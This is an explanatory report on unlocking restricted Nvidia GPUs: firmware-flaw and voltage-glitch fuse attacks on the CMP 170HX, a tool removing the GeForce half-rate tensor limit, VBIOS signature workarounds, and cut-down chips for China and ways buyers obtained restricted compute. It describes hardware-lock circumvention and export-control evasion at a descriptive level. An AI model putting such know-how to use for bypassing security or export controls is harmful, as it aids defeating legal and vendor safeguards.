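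In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*. The paper reported a memory-safety flaw (an error that lets data overwrite memory it should not reach) in signed firmware on Falcon, the security processor, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). An attacker could exploit it without Nvidia's secret key or physical access to the inside of the card. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt that September, described an unlock based on the same class of flaw.

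As with driver 470.05, the signature was genuine, but that did not guarantee that the code was free of mistakes. The software unlock left the fuses at their factory values and made the chip act on different ones.

Tools for owners followed within weeks. The best known was Amogh Munikote's CMP Unlocker, a modification of Nvidia's Linux driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported on 18 August that the tool raised the 8 GB card's memory to 64 GB and the 10 GB card's to 40 GB. The 8 GB card therefore turned out to be the better buy.

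Some reports said the 10 GB card could provide 80 GB. King of Computer Media wrote that the researchers had confirmed this by writing different data across all the memory and reading it back, and Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* gave the same figure for some 10 GB models. Later evidence points to 40 GB. Popular AI (2026), in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*, describes an experimental setting that made the 10 GB card report 80 GB, but programs froze or failed when they used more than about half of it. The researchers may have had an unusual card, or King of Computer Media may have confused the two versions.

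### What the software unlock delivered

The most useful measurements come from a test of eight unlocked 8 GB cards rented in July 2026. A participant in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, reproduced the results. The table compares the measurements with the A100's rated speeds, multiplied by 70/108 because the mining card has fewer SMs.

| Type of calculation | Expected from 70 SMs | Measured |
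|---|---|---|
| Single precision (FP32) | 12.6 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS |
| Double precision (FP64), on tensor cores | 12.6 TFLOPS | 11.6 TFLOPS |
| TF32, on tensor cores | 101 TFLOPS | 79 TFLOPS |
| Half precision (FP16), on tensor cores | 202 TFLOPS | 163 TFLOPS |
| 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), on tensor cores | 404 TOPS | 44 TOPS |

The test measured 163 TFLOPS in half precision, about 80% of the tensor cores' rated speed. Programs rarely reach the rated speed, so this result suggests that nothing was limiting the cores in half precision. Krohn's figure of 200 TFLOPS is higher because it is close to the theoretical maximum.

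King of Computer Media gives a single-precision speed of 94 TFLOPS after the unlock, but a GA100 die could reach only 23 TFLOPS even with all 128 SMs running at 1.41 GHz. The same report gives the improvement as about 31-fold, which would raise 0.39 TFLOPS to about 12 and agrees with the test. The 94 TFLOPS may be a result for TF32, a format in which the tensor cores round single-precision numbers before multiplying them.

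INT8 was still restricted. The cards reached 44 trillion operations per second (TOPS), about a ninth of the expected speed. This made INT8 slower than 16-bit half precision, although it is twice as fast on a real A100. A later benchmark of the ordinary arithmetic units on a similar card suggests that 70 SMs could deliver about 46 TOPS without tensor cores, so the tensor cores may have contributed nothing. Owners could avoid the limit by choosing models that store their parameters in 4 bits but calculate in 16.

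The tester ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, on eight unlocked cards. The model processed a prompt of 131,000 tokens at 2,675 tokens per second and generated 30 tokens per second. The compressed model takes up 388 GB, while eight cards as Nvidia sold them have 64 GB in total. A single unlocked card ran a compressed model with 72 billion parameters at 27 tokens per second. In three image and video tests, the card was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as an RTX 3090.

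The slow connection still mattered, because these cards had the original four lanes at the original speed. When the tester split every layer of the 72-billion-parameter model between two cards, the model processed prompts only about 40% as fast as when each card held half the layers. Putting half the layers on each card requires just one transfer between the cards per pass through the model. Text generation was 16% faster with every layer split, because the cards exchange only a little data at a time during generation.

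Another participant in the thread called the card a poor choice and posted a table that gave its estimated speed with a 70-billion-parameter model as 2.5 to 4 tokens per second. The measured speed was 27 tokens per second, almost seven times the top of that range. The table also listed the lack of error correction, of support from Nvidia and of evidence from round-the-clock use, and these objections are harder to dismiss.

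### Changing the fuses

On 10 November 2026, hardware researcher Kate Land reported a fault-injection flaw in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. Briefly disturbing the chip's power supply causes an error, which let her blow additional fuses on the GA100 die.

A chip's security can rest on the assumption that blowing a fuse only removes capabilities, so an owner who manages to blow one gains nothing. Kate found that blowing some additional fuses on this die relaxed restrictions instead. Nvidia's design was therefore safe only as long as the factory alone could write to the fuses.

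Her modified cards had 80 GB of memory and 120 to 126 active SMs, more than the 108 in any A100 that Nvidia sells. Two of the cards also detected each other over NVLink. The original card's memory bus is wide enough for four stacks, which at 16 GB each would give the 64 GB of the software unlock. The last 16 GB probably came from a fifth stack that Nvidia had disabled. Memory reads were also faster in her benchmark, at 1,883 GB/s compared with 1,600 in the July test.

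Kate wrote that the cards ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. That comparison used half-precision FMA on the ordinary arithmetic units:

| Card | Half-precision FMA |
|---|---|
| CMP 170HX, software unlock | 50.1 TFLOPS |
| A100 | 72.5 TFLOPS |
| CMP 170HX, altered fuses | 85.9 TFLOPS |

The card in this test had 124 active SMs, 15% more than an A100, which accounts for most of its 18% lead. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, objected that the claim rested on a single benchmark. The objection is fair, because AI models run mostly on the tensor cores, which this benchmark does not use. The benchmark also does not settle whether INT8 is still restricted, since Kate's INT8 figure of 81 TOPS comes from the ordinary units too.

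She listed PCIe 4.0 among the features the method could unlock, but her published benchmark ran at PCIe 3.0 speed. She had not tested the video decoder, the image decoder or the function that divides one GPU among several users.

Nvidia turned off 58 SMs on each CMP 170HX, most of them evidently to create a cheaper product. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia made the card from dies that had failed the requirements for an A100. But 50 to 56 of the disabled SMs worked on Kate's cards, so dies like these had more than enough good SMs for an A100. They may have failed some other test, such as one of power consumption or memory.

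### Success rates and risks

Nobody seems to have counted how often either unlock fails. In the July test, all eight cards passed a check of every byte of their 64 GB, their speeds differed by less than 2.5%, and none had a serious fault. But someone had already unlocked those cards and chosen to rent them out, so the test is little help in judging how many cards fail to unlock. One owner in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* had not seen anyone report a failure, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

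Popular AI reports that Kate examined ten 8 GB cards for the fuse attack and found 80 GB of usable memory on nine and 64 GB on the tenth. With so few cards, the true share with 80 GB could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The attack's success rate could be lower, because an owner can damage a good card in the attempt. In the following weeks some owners reported reaching 80 GB, and others reported failures while writing the fuses. One hobbyist needed nearly 15 hours and help from AI coding tools.

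Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, put the cost of the hack at $8, though the labour and risk matter more. An owner can undo the software unlock by returning to the original driver, but a wrongly blown fuse is permanent. Someone who already has 64 GB from the free tool would risk a card worth more than $1,000 for another 16 GB and the extra SMs. That may be worth it for a hobbyist, but less so for a company that needs a hundred identical cards.

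According to King of Computer Media, Pry's paper also found no way to turn on the error correction built into the card's memory chips. A fault in memory that Nvidia never tested for sale could therefore change a number without warning, as a faulty fourth core on a Phenom II could. The July test would have caught permanent faults but not necessarily ones that appear after weeks of use.

### Used prices and Nvidia's response

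The price of a used card rose about sixfold within weeks of the software unlock. The 2026 figures come mainly from owners' recollections in the Nvidia forum thread and reports by King of Computer Media and Digital Citizen.

| Date | Price of a CMP 170HX |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | $4,500 |
| 2023 | $400 to $500 in China |
| 2026, before the unlock became public | $150 to $200 |
| The day it became public | $600 |
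| August 2026 | $1,000 to $1,500 on eBay, about $420 to $550 in China |

The 2021 price comes from a listing reported in *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500* (Tyson, 2021). Tom's Hardware still called the CMP 170HX a $250 card on 18 August, which was probably the price from before the news. The memory shortage that was making all graphics cards expensive in 2026 cannot explain why the price tripled in a day.

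Much of the gain went to people who already held the cards. A participant in the thread, who later paid about $1,100 each for ten cards, said that Alibaba sellers who had agreed to $500 to $600 cancelled or demanded twice as much. King of Computer Media also passed on warnings about merchants who used the news to raise the price of cards that were still locked or could not be unlocked.

Xing estimated that Nvidia had sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of these cards, based on the company's total mining-card revenue and guesses about each model's share of it. If all of the cards still worked and each rose $1,000 in price, the unlock would be worth $12 million to $37 million. Even at the higher price, a card with 64 GB was cheap compared with a used 40 GB A100, which cost several hundred thousand New Taiwan dollars (NT$100,000 is about $3,100).

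Nvidia does not seem to have responded publicly to either unlock. Kate told its product security team about her findings before publishing them. People discussed prices and benchmarks of unlocked cards on Nvidia's forum.

Nvidia could do little about cards it had already sold. It could fix the flawed firmware and block unlocked cards in new drivers, but owners could keep the old firmware and drivers. The flaw behind the fuse attack is in the silicon, so no update can remove it. Nvidia also had little to lose commercially, since it had stopped selling the card and its newest accelerators were far faster. Munikote stopped developing CMP Unlocker in late November for unclear reasons, but others continued the work.

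### The limits that remained in June

Pry's paper listed several limits that the software unlock could not remove. King of Computer Media notes that it described their status as "no method found" rather than as proof that they were unbreakable. Five months later, several of the remaining limits had fallen:

| Limit | After the software unlock | After the fuse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the 8 GB card | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards |
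| Active SMs | 70 | 120 to 126 |
| PCIe speed | Version 2.0, no method found for 3.0 | Version 3.0 in a benchmark |
| NVLink | Off | Recognised between two cards |
| PCIe lanes without capacitors | Usable only after soldering | Usable only after soldering |

The capacitors are the one entry that did not change. No software or fuse can replace a missing part, but anyone who can solder 24 tiny components can add them, so leaving these cheap parts off the board stopped only owners who could not solder.

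Pry had looked for flaws in software and found a restriction that software could not bypass. Kate's method was not subject to that restriction because it attacked the circuits that read the fuses. The weight of a finding of "no method found" therefore depends on who searched, with what equipment and for how long.

Others had drawn firmer conclusions from similar searches. In 2023 niconiconi wrote that modifying the VBIOS would be impossible for the foreseeable future because of Nvidia's signatures. No one is known to have forged one since, but the limits were removed another way. In 2025 Xing knew of no way to restore double-precision speed, and a year later the software unlock restored it. In September 2026, eight weeks before Kate published her results, Krohn wrote that 64 GB was all the usable memory and concluded that neither fuses nor defects caused the limits.

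The card's limits held for almost five years, but for much of that time few people had a reason to attack them. In 2021, most hobbyists would not have risked the card's mining income on an experiment. After Ethereum mining ended, the card was obscure and sold for a few hundred dollars. Progress was quick once large language models had made 64 GB of fast memory valuable and Pry had shown how to attack the limits. Kate built on Pry's work, and by her account another researcher had already found the same fuse flaw independently.

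## The half-speed tensor limit on GeForce RTX cards

The work on mining cards soon spread to ordinary gaming cards. In October 2026, hobbyists removed a limit that Nvidia had applied to the GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. The limit made these cards do one of the most common calculations in AI at half the rate of professional cards built on the same dies.

### What runs at half speed

A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. If the numbers are in FP16, a 16-bit format, the core can keep the total in FP16 or in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series*, GeForce cards run at half the rate when the total is in FP32. The RTX A6000, a workstation card with the same die as the RTX 3090, has no such limit.

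Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* points out that Nvidia's published specifications include the half rate, and that it does not apply to professional Turing and Ampere cards. WinFuture's *Schlechte Nachricht für Gamer* (2026) compares an unlocked GeForce with the RTX 6000 Ada, a professional card from the next generation, Ada Lovelace. The comparison suggests that this card also runs at the full rate.

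The more precise total matters because AI models add up very long lists of products. Suppose a core adds 1 to an FP16 total 4,096 times. FP16 keeps only 11 significant binary digits, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. The sum of 2,048 and 1 rounds back to 2,048, so the total stops there. An FP32 total would stay exact up to about 16.8 million. Real tensor cores add several products at once and real data contain negative numbers, so the errors are usually smaller, but a long FP16 sum can still lose many small contributions. Training depends on such contributions because it improves a model through many tiny corrections. TechSpot writes that most training and much of the everyday running of models rely on FP32 totals.

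Owners could already get the full rate by keeping totals in FP16 and accepting the errors, much as owners of the CMP 170HX avoided its throttled instruction. This did not work for BF16, because Nvidia's tensor cores add up BF16 products only in FP32. Developers often prefer this 16-bit format for training. It covers a wider range of values than FP16 but has fewer significant digits.

Gamers lost almost nothing from the limit. Olšan noted that it did not seem to slow DLSS, Nvidia's technique for improving game images with a neural network, and concluded that Nvidia had probably slowed only the instructions that serious AI users needed. By McAfee's reasoning, this was a good feature to limit.

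### Signed VBIOS files and the ways round them

Owners of older Radeon cards had restored disabled cores by installing another card's VBIOS. Nvidia largely prevented this on its own cards by checking VBIOS signatures, starting with the Maxwell generation. Edited files then stopped working, and NVFlash, Nvidia's program for writing a VBIOS to a card, also rejected many genuine files because they were for a different board.

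In 2023 two hobbyists released programs, OMGVflash and nvflashk, that wrote files NVFlash had rejected. Owners could use them to install the VBIOS of a similar card from another manufacturer, usually to get a higher power limit. The signature on such a file was genuine, so it passed the card's signature check. Edited files written with these programs worked only on cards up to Turing. The programs did not always work, and one developer told users that some cards needed his program and others needed his rival's.

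The next method loads an edited VBIOS without writing to the card's memory chip, so the original stays in place. TechSpot's *This mod lets Nvidia GeForce owners run a custom VBIOS* reported that a developer released an editor for VBIOS files in October 2026, along with two programs that load the edited file on RTX 30, 40 and 50 cards. On Windows, the loader uses an existing feature of Nvidia's driver that accepts a replacement file when the card starts. On Linux, the developer changed the driver's published source code, as tiny corp had done to enable direct transfers between cards. On both systems, the firmware that manages the GPU then takes its settings from the edited file.

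The signature check apparently protected the copy of the settings stored on the card but not the copy the driver supplied later. Someone assessing a similar lock would need to find every point where the chip accepts settings, because a check at one does not protect the others.

The editor changes power limits, voltages and fan settings. In the developer's tests, an RTX 5080 went from 360 to 500 watts and an RTX 5090 reached 800 watts, although its power connector is rated for only 600. Owners can also lower the voltage to keep the card cooler. None of the reports mentions an edited VBIOS that removes the tensor limit. The developer expects Nvidia to block the method in a future driver.

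### The October unlock

Zagitta's *gpu-unlock* was the first published tool to remove the tensor limit, and it brought RTX 30 cards up to the rate of "their professional equivalents". It was public by 18 October, the date of a test cited in ソフトアンテナ's *RTX 30シリーズのAI性能が最大2倍に？*. Within about a week, other developers adapted it for the RTX 40 series and then the RTX 20 series. By then the limit had lasted eight years on the RTX 20 series and four on the RTX 40 series.

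The tool is a small addition to the Linux kernel that runs before Nvidia's driver. It changes the setting inside the GPU that selects the speed of the affected instructions. Nvidia's unmodified driver then takes over the card as if the limit had never existed. GeForce cards therefore had working circuits for the full rate, and Nvidia had neither cut them off nor blown a fuse to fix the lower speed permanently.

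A loss of power undoes the change. Olšan wrote that it lasts until a restart, while WinFuture wrote that it lasts until the GPU loses power. The Linux tool applies it again at every start, so a desktop owner would hardly notice the difference. But a laptop may turn off its idle graphics chip to save power, and the limit can then return without warning, according to a summary of the project in yoon731's *gpu-unlock* (2026).

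Windows users at first had only experimental versions. In early November a developer called physicsdolphin released nv-uefi-unlocker, which runs from a USB stick before Windows starts. Huculak reports in *Your NVIDIA GPU may have more AI performance to give* (2026) that the owner must repeat the procedure each time the computer has been fully off. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Jelentős AI-gyorsítás Nvidia kártyákon moddal* (2026), the owner also has to turn off Secure Boot, the computer's check on start-up software. A company's security department probably would not accept that, though a hobbyist might.

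#### Whether it uses the flaw published in June

The unlock probably relies on the flaw in signed security-processor firmware that Pry disclosed in June, or a similar one. ソフトアンテナ traces Zagitta's method to the CMP Unlocker, the tool that followed Pry's paper, and WinFuture says the new tools build on earlier unlocks of mining cards. Tom's Hardware calls the method a firmware exploit. The tool also downloads a copy of Nvidia's firmware during installation and needs it to work, which would make sense if it used a mistake in genuine signed code to change a protected setting. But none of these reports names Pry's paper, and a shared method does not prove that every card generation has exactly the same flaw.

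If the link is right, a flaw that Pry demonstrated on an obsolete mining card also opened a lock on millions of gaming cards about four months later. Nvidia used related security designs across its products, so the flaw could cost the company more than the value of the mining card alone suggested.

### From peak rates to finished work

The limit halves the rate of the affected instructions, so removing it can at most double their speed at the same clock. Several cards came close to that doubling in simple tests. The figures below come from Harper's *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (2026) and from ソフトアンテナ.

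| Card | Format | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | FP16 | 165.6 TFLOPS | 331.6 TFLOPS | 100% |
| RTX 3090 Ti | BF16 | 87.5 TFLOPS | 157.4 TFLOPS | 80% |
| RTX 3090 | BF16 | 77.5 TFLOPS | 129.6 TFLOPS | 67% |
| RTX 3090 | TF32 | 40.2 TFLOPS | 69.8 TFLOPS | 74% |
| RTX 2080 Ti | FP16 | 59.9 TFLOPS | 111 TFLOPS | 85% |

The RTX 4090's result is the rate at which the chip can issue instructions when nothing else limits it. Realistic matrix multiplications ran only 12 to 34% faster when an independent owner tested them on the same model, according to TechSpot. The developer of the RTX 20 version measured gains of 36 to 64% in matrix tests, also below the figure in the table.

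Power explains part of the gap. An RTX 4090 reaches its normal power limit before large matrix multiplications reach the new maximum speed, according to yoon731's summary. ソフトアンテナ reports that the smallest gain was on a card limited to 225 watts. The RTX 3090 Ti in the table had a limit of 450 watts and gained 80% with BF16 but only 35% with FP16. One possible reason is that FP16 numbers have more significant digits, so multiplying them takes more energy. An owner could raise the power limit with an edited VBIOS, but this would combine two unofficial modifications and risk melting an expensive power connector.

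#### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Even much faster matrix multiplication barely speeds up a chatbot's replies, because the model generates them one token at a time. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model stored in BF16 take up 16 GB. An RTX 3090's memory can deliver about 936 GB per second, so reading all of them once takes about 17 milliseconds. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total.

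| Task | Reading the parameters | Calculation before | Calculation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one token | 17 ms | 0.21 ms | 0.12 ms |
| Read an 8,000-token prompt | 17 ms | 1,650 ms | 990 ms |

Writing a token is memory-bound, because the card must read all the parameters but does very little calculation with them. The calculation takes about 1% of the time, so the unlock speeds up writing by at most 0.5%, and not at all if the card calculates while it reads. When the card processes the prompt, it reads each parameter once and uses it for all 8,000 tokens, which makes the work compute-bound. In this simplified example, the unlock cuts the time to process the prompt from roughly 1.7 seconds to one second, a speedup of about 65%.

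Reading actual prompts speeds up less, because it also involves work that the limit never affected. WinFuture reports gains of 14 to 36% for the RTX 3090. If the affected multiplications become 1.67 times as fast, these gains imply that they took up about 31 to 66% of the original time, by the same formula as for direct transfers between cards.

A server that answers many people at once can use each parameter for all of them in a single pass. The RTX 3090 in the example would become compute-bound at about 83 simultaneous answers before the unlock and about 138 after it. The unlock therefore makes little difference below 83 answers, but could give nearly the full 67% speedup above 138. At that point, however, the 8 GB left on the card for conversations would allow less than 60 MB each, enough for only a few hundred words in a typical model of this size. A hosting firm would therefore struggle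 to get the full benefit from a 24 GB card with this model, though it could do better with a smaller or compressed model whose calculations still use 16-bit numbers.

#### Reported gains by task

The two main projects have published these results, as yoon731 and Huculak report them:

| Task | gpu-unlock | nv-uefi-unlocker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 25 to 55% | Up to 19% |
| Writing answers | No change | About 5% |
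| Generating images | 30 to 55% | 14 to 75%, including video |
| Fine-tuning a model in BF16 | 25 to 50% | No figure |

The first column combines reports from users with different cards and power settings. The language-model results in the second column come from a computer with two GPUs, running a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither column is a controlled comparison, so the gain on a particular computer may not fall near the middle of a range. HardverFokusz.hu reports that an RTX 3080 generated images 28.8% faster.

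Huculak also reports that nv-uefi-unlocker raised tensor speed by up to 2.6 times. Removing a half-rate limit can at most double the speed, so the comparison probably includes another change, such as a different clock speed or a second restriction. The projects also disagree about the 8-bit format FP8. The gpu-unlock figures show no gain for FP8 models, whereas physicsdolphin measured up to 1.9 times the speed on tensor cores. The tool physicsdolphin tested may change more settings, or the FP8 models may have had another bottleneck.

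This unlock should not make results less accurate, unlike one that enables defective cores. According to the gpu-unlock project, the output is identical to the last bit. Zagitta considers hardware damage very unlikely because the card's normal power and temperature controls remain active, but the developer of the RTX 20 version warns that running the tensor cores at full speed may damage the card. Nobody seems to have published a long-term test.

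### Used cards and professional buyers

By 1 December more than 21,000 people had bookmarked the gpu-unlock project on GitHub, up from about 6,800 in late October. The bookmarks indicate interest but not how many people installed the tool. yoon731 mentions more than 100 reports from owners of RTX 30 cards and calls support for the other two generations experimental.

WinFuture feared that companies would buy up used RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI data centres and drive up prices for gamers. Companies have some reason to do so, because if fine-tuning runs 25 to 50% faster, 100 unlocked cards can do the work of 125 to 150 locked ones. But unlike the CMP 170HX unlock, this one adds no memory. An RTX 3090 still has 24 GB, compared with 48 GB on the RTX A6000, and many professional buyers pay for the memory. The driver licence also still prohibits most data centre use. A sharp price rise like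 that of the CMP 170HX therefore seems less likely, but there are no sales figures yet to confirm this.

### What Nvidia can still correct

Nvidia does not seem to have responded publicly to the tensor unlock. Olšan said Nvidia might block the method with new drivers, or with a new VBIOS on cards still in production.

A new driver could check the speed setting when it loads and either restore the limit or refuse to run. But owners could keep their current driver, as miners did, and with cards this old they would mainly miss security fixes and improvements for new games. Until Nvidia releases such a driver, the tool needs less upkeep than the patches for encoding and direct transfers, because it does not modify the driver and so does not need a new version for every driver release.

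Correcting the firmware flaw itself is harder. Nvidia can publish a repaired version, but the old one still carries a valid signature, and the unlock tool includes a copy of it. To prevent this, the card would have to reject the old version, for example by comparing its version number with a minimum recorded in fuses. It is unclear from the reports whether Nvidia can still raise such a minimum on these cards. Even if it can, owners who want the faster speed are unlikely to install the update. Nvidia has a better chance of fixing the flaw on cards it has not yet sold.

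The tools do not work on the RTX 50 series, which has the same limit. Nvidia's specifications for the RTX 5090 list about 419 TFLOPS with FP16 totals and 210 with FP32. Nvidia may have fixed the flaw or changed the security design around it, or developers may not have found a way to bypass the limit yet. The VBIOS loaders do work on RTX 50 cards, so at least one other settings file can be changed, but a higher power limit does not restore the full tensor rate.

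## Nvidia chips cut down for China

The limits described so far mostly protected Nvidia's own prices. Since 2022 Nvidia has also cut features from chips because US law bars it from selling the full versions freely in China. Nvidia loses little revenue when a Chinese buyer undoes such a cut, because it has no better card it can legally offer. One reader of Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* concluded that the limiter was only for show. But if an unlock became public, Nvidia could lose the ability to sell the chip in China. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around her limits to allow AI work, she would control it "the very next day".

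### From link speed to processing power

The October 2022 rules covered chips that reached both a limit on processing power and a limit of 600 GB/s on the speed of links to other chips. According to CSIS, officials assumed that AI capability came from powerful chips networked in large numbers. Nvidia complied by slowing the links. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The H800 was a version of the H100, which had a link speed of 900 GB/s. CSIS gives 300 GB/s for the H800, though other published specifications list 400 GB/s.

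CSIS argues that officials had put too much weight on link speed. Buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and a manufacturer could sell a chip with a "configurable" link that the customer could speed up later. CSIS gives no example of a chip sold that way.

A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link limit with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that these changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

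| TPP | Performance density | Data centre chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Exempt |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice | Exempt |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice | Exempt |

The table shows the 2023 rules for exports to China. Officials would refuse licence applications by default. For exports that required advance notice, they had 25 days to object.

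Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, multiply the RTX 4090's peak of 330.3 trillion operations per second by 16 bits to get a TPP of 5,285, which is over the limit even for a gaming card. The RTX 4090D, the version for China, has 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, so at the same clock speed its TPP is 5,285 × 14,592/16,384, or about 4,707.

Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the RTX 5090, but a technique for skipping zeros doubles that figure. Without the doubling, the card's TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. The same calculation gives 4,750 for the RTX 5090D, which is advertised at 2,375 trillion. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D Full Specs* lists 296.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia therefore set both gaming cards within 2% of the limit. The 5090D's die is about 750 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.3. The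 card would have needed a licence if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres.

The H20, a data centre chip, had no such exemption. It uses the H100's die, which is about 814 square millimetres. At that size, a TPP of 2,400 or more gives a density of at least 2.9, which the rules covered. Below 2,400, the density is too low for the last row of the table to apply. Nvidia could therefore sell the chip without notice only if its TPP was under 2,400. The H20 is rated at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

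The H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the H20 has only 15% of the H100's peak speed. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, which can't be right for this kind of arithmetic because it would give the H20 a TPP of nearly 12,000.

### Where Nvidia applied the cuts

Export rules limit what a chip can do but let the vendor choose how to enforce the limit. Nvidia has used several layers of enforcement, and its specifications don't show all of them.

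| Chip | Main cut from the full version | Enforcement layer |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Unclear |
| H800 | Links, from 900 to 300 or 400 GB/s | Unclear |
| H20 | 41% fewer cores, and slower tensor cores | Cores probably fused off, the rest unclear |
| RTX 4090D | 11% fewer cores | Cores probably fused off, plus firmware and driver limits |
| RTX 5090D | 29% lower AI speed | Firmware or driver suspected |
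| RTX 5090D V2 | Also 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and 25% less bandwidth | Fewer memory chips, the rest unclear |

An A100 has 12 links of 50 GB/s each, and the A800's 400 GB/s equals the bandwidth of eight. Nvidia probably turned off four links and left the others at full speed. It could have done that with a fuse, signed firmware or the server's board, and a buyer trying to restore the links would face a very different problem in each case.

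Missing cores explain only part of the H20's lower performance. Gupta and colleagues cite a report that it has 41% fewer cores than the H100. That alone would leave a TPP of about 9,300, four times the actual figure, so each remaining core must do matrix arithmetic at roughly a quarter of the H100's rate. If firmware sets this lower rate, as with the tensor limit on GeForce cards, an unlock could make the H20 almost four times as fast and raise its TPP to nearly twice the 4,800 limit. If Nvidia used fuses, a buyer would need something closer to the fuse attack on the A100 die.

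When the RTX 4090D launched, TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia had added firmware and driver limits to stop owners from turning it into an RTX 4090, and had given the chip a different internal code and device ID. A false ID would not re-enable disabled cores, as with the Quadro conversions.

The RTX 5090D has the same number of cores and the same clock speeds as the RTX 5090. Before its launch, a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell wrote that the card locked itself about three seconds after detecting AI or mining work. The user also said it could not work together with other cards and owners could not change its power limit. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that Nvidia relied heavily on the driver or firmware to restrict the card.

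One forum post about an unreleased card is weak evidence, and this one is inconsistent. The user said that the lock affected the use of trained AI models but not generative AI, which also uses trained models. Later tests suggest that the card can run AI programs normally. A constant 29% cut in tensor speed would explain the advertised figures without any detector, but Nvidia has not said how it made the cut.

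Nvidia then reportedly told its partners to stop shipping the card. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* described leaked plans for a replacement with bandwidth cut from 1.79 TB/s to 1.34 TB/s, just below a new limit of 1.4 TB/s for China. Nvidia evidently made the cut by fitting 12 memory chips instead of 16, so restoring the full bandwidth would require soldering on four more chips and finding a way to turn on the extra memory connections.

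Wccftech's *China Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks* reports tests by the Chinese site Expreview. The V2 was about 2% slower than the original 5090 D in games, up to 10% slower in AI tests and up to 25% slower in productivity programs. The largest slowdown matches the 25% cut in memory bandwidth. Text generation with a language model could slow by about as much, because it is limited by memory bandwidth.

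### Attempts to regain the lost speed

Nvidia did not lock the RTX 4090D's power limit, and Tom's Hardware reported that owners could raise it to 600 watts and overclock the card to regain the lost performance. By the calculation above, a 2% overclock takes the card past a TPP of 4,800, and one of about 12% brings it level with the RTX 4090. The remedy is only partial, because the disabled cores stay off and the card uses more power for the same work.

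The power limit on the RTX 5090D could also be raised. In 2025 someone leaked firmware that set it to 2,001 watts on a Galax model. Khan's *ASUS Unofficial XOC BIOS With 2001W Power Limit Is Now Available* describes a similar file for an ASUS model. PC Games Hardware's *2.001-Watt-BIOS geleakt* (2025) reports that the Galax file could not be loaded onto a regular RTX 5090. These reports cover the power limit, not the AI limit.

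Nobody seems to have publicly shown an RTX 5090D running at the full AI speed of an RTX 5090. A lack of public reports is weaker evidence that nobody has restored the full link speed of an A800 or H800, or the tensor speed of an H20. Owners of gaming cards like to post their results, but these chips mostly belong to companies with data centres. A company that succeeded would gain nothing by publishing the method and might prompt the US government to block the next chip.

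The export calculation doesn't count the speed gained from the tensor unlock of October 2026. The RTX 4090's TPP is calculated from its speed with 16-bit totals, which Nvidia never halved. The unlock doubles only the peak speed with 32-bit totals, so the TPP stays at 5,285. If the tool works on the RTX 4090D, that card could become much faster at training while its TPP stays below 4,800.

### What buyers did instead

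Chinese companies had several ways to get more computing power without unlocking anything. They could stockpile chips, because each rule took months to prepare and often leaked. Gupta and colleagues describe companies stockpiling A100s and other chips before restrictions took effect. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

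Buyers in China could also buy smuggled chips. CSIS mentions orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its share of the server and cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips.

To avoid the customs problem, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A renter gets the full chip, so there is no lock to remove. Gupta and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies under US sanctions, used A100s through a cloud company called AI-Galaxy.

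#### Bigger memories and extra cores

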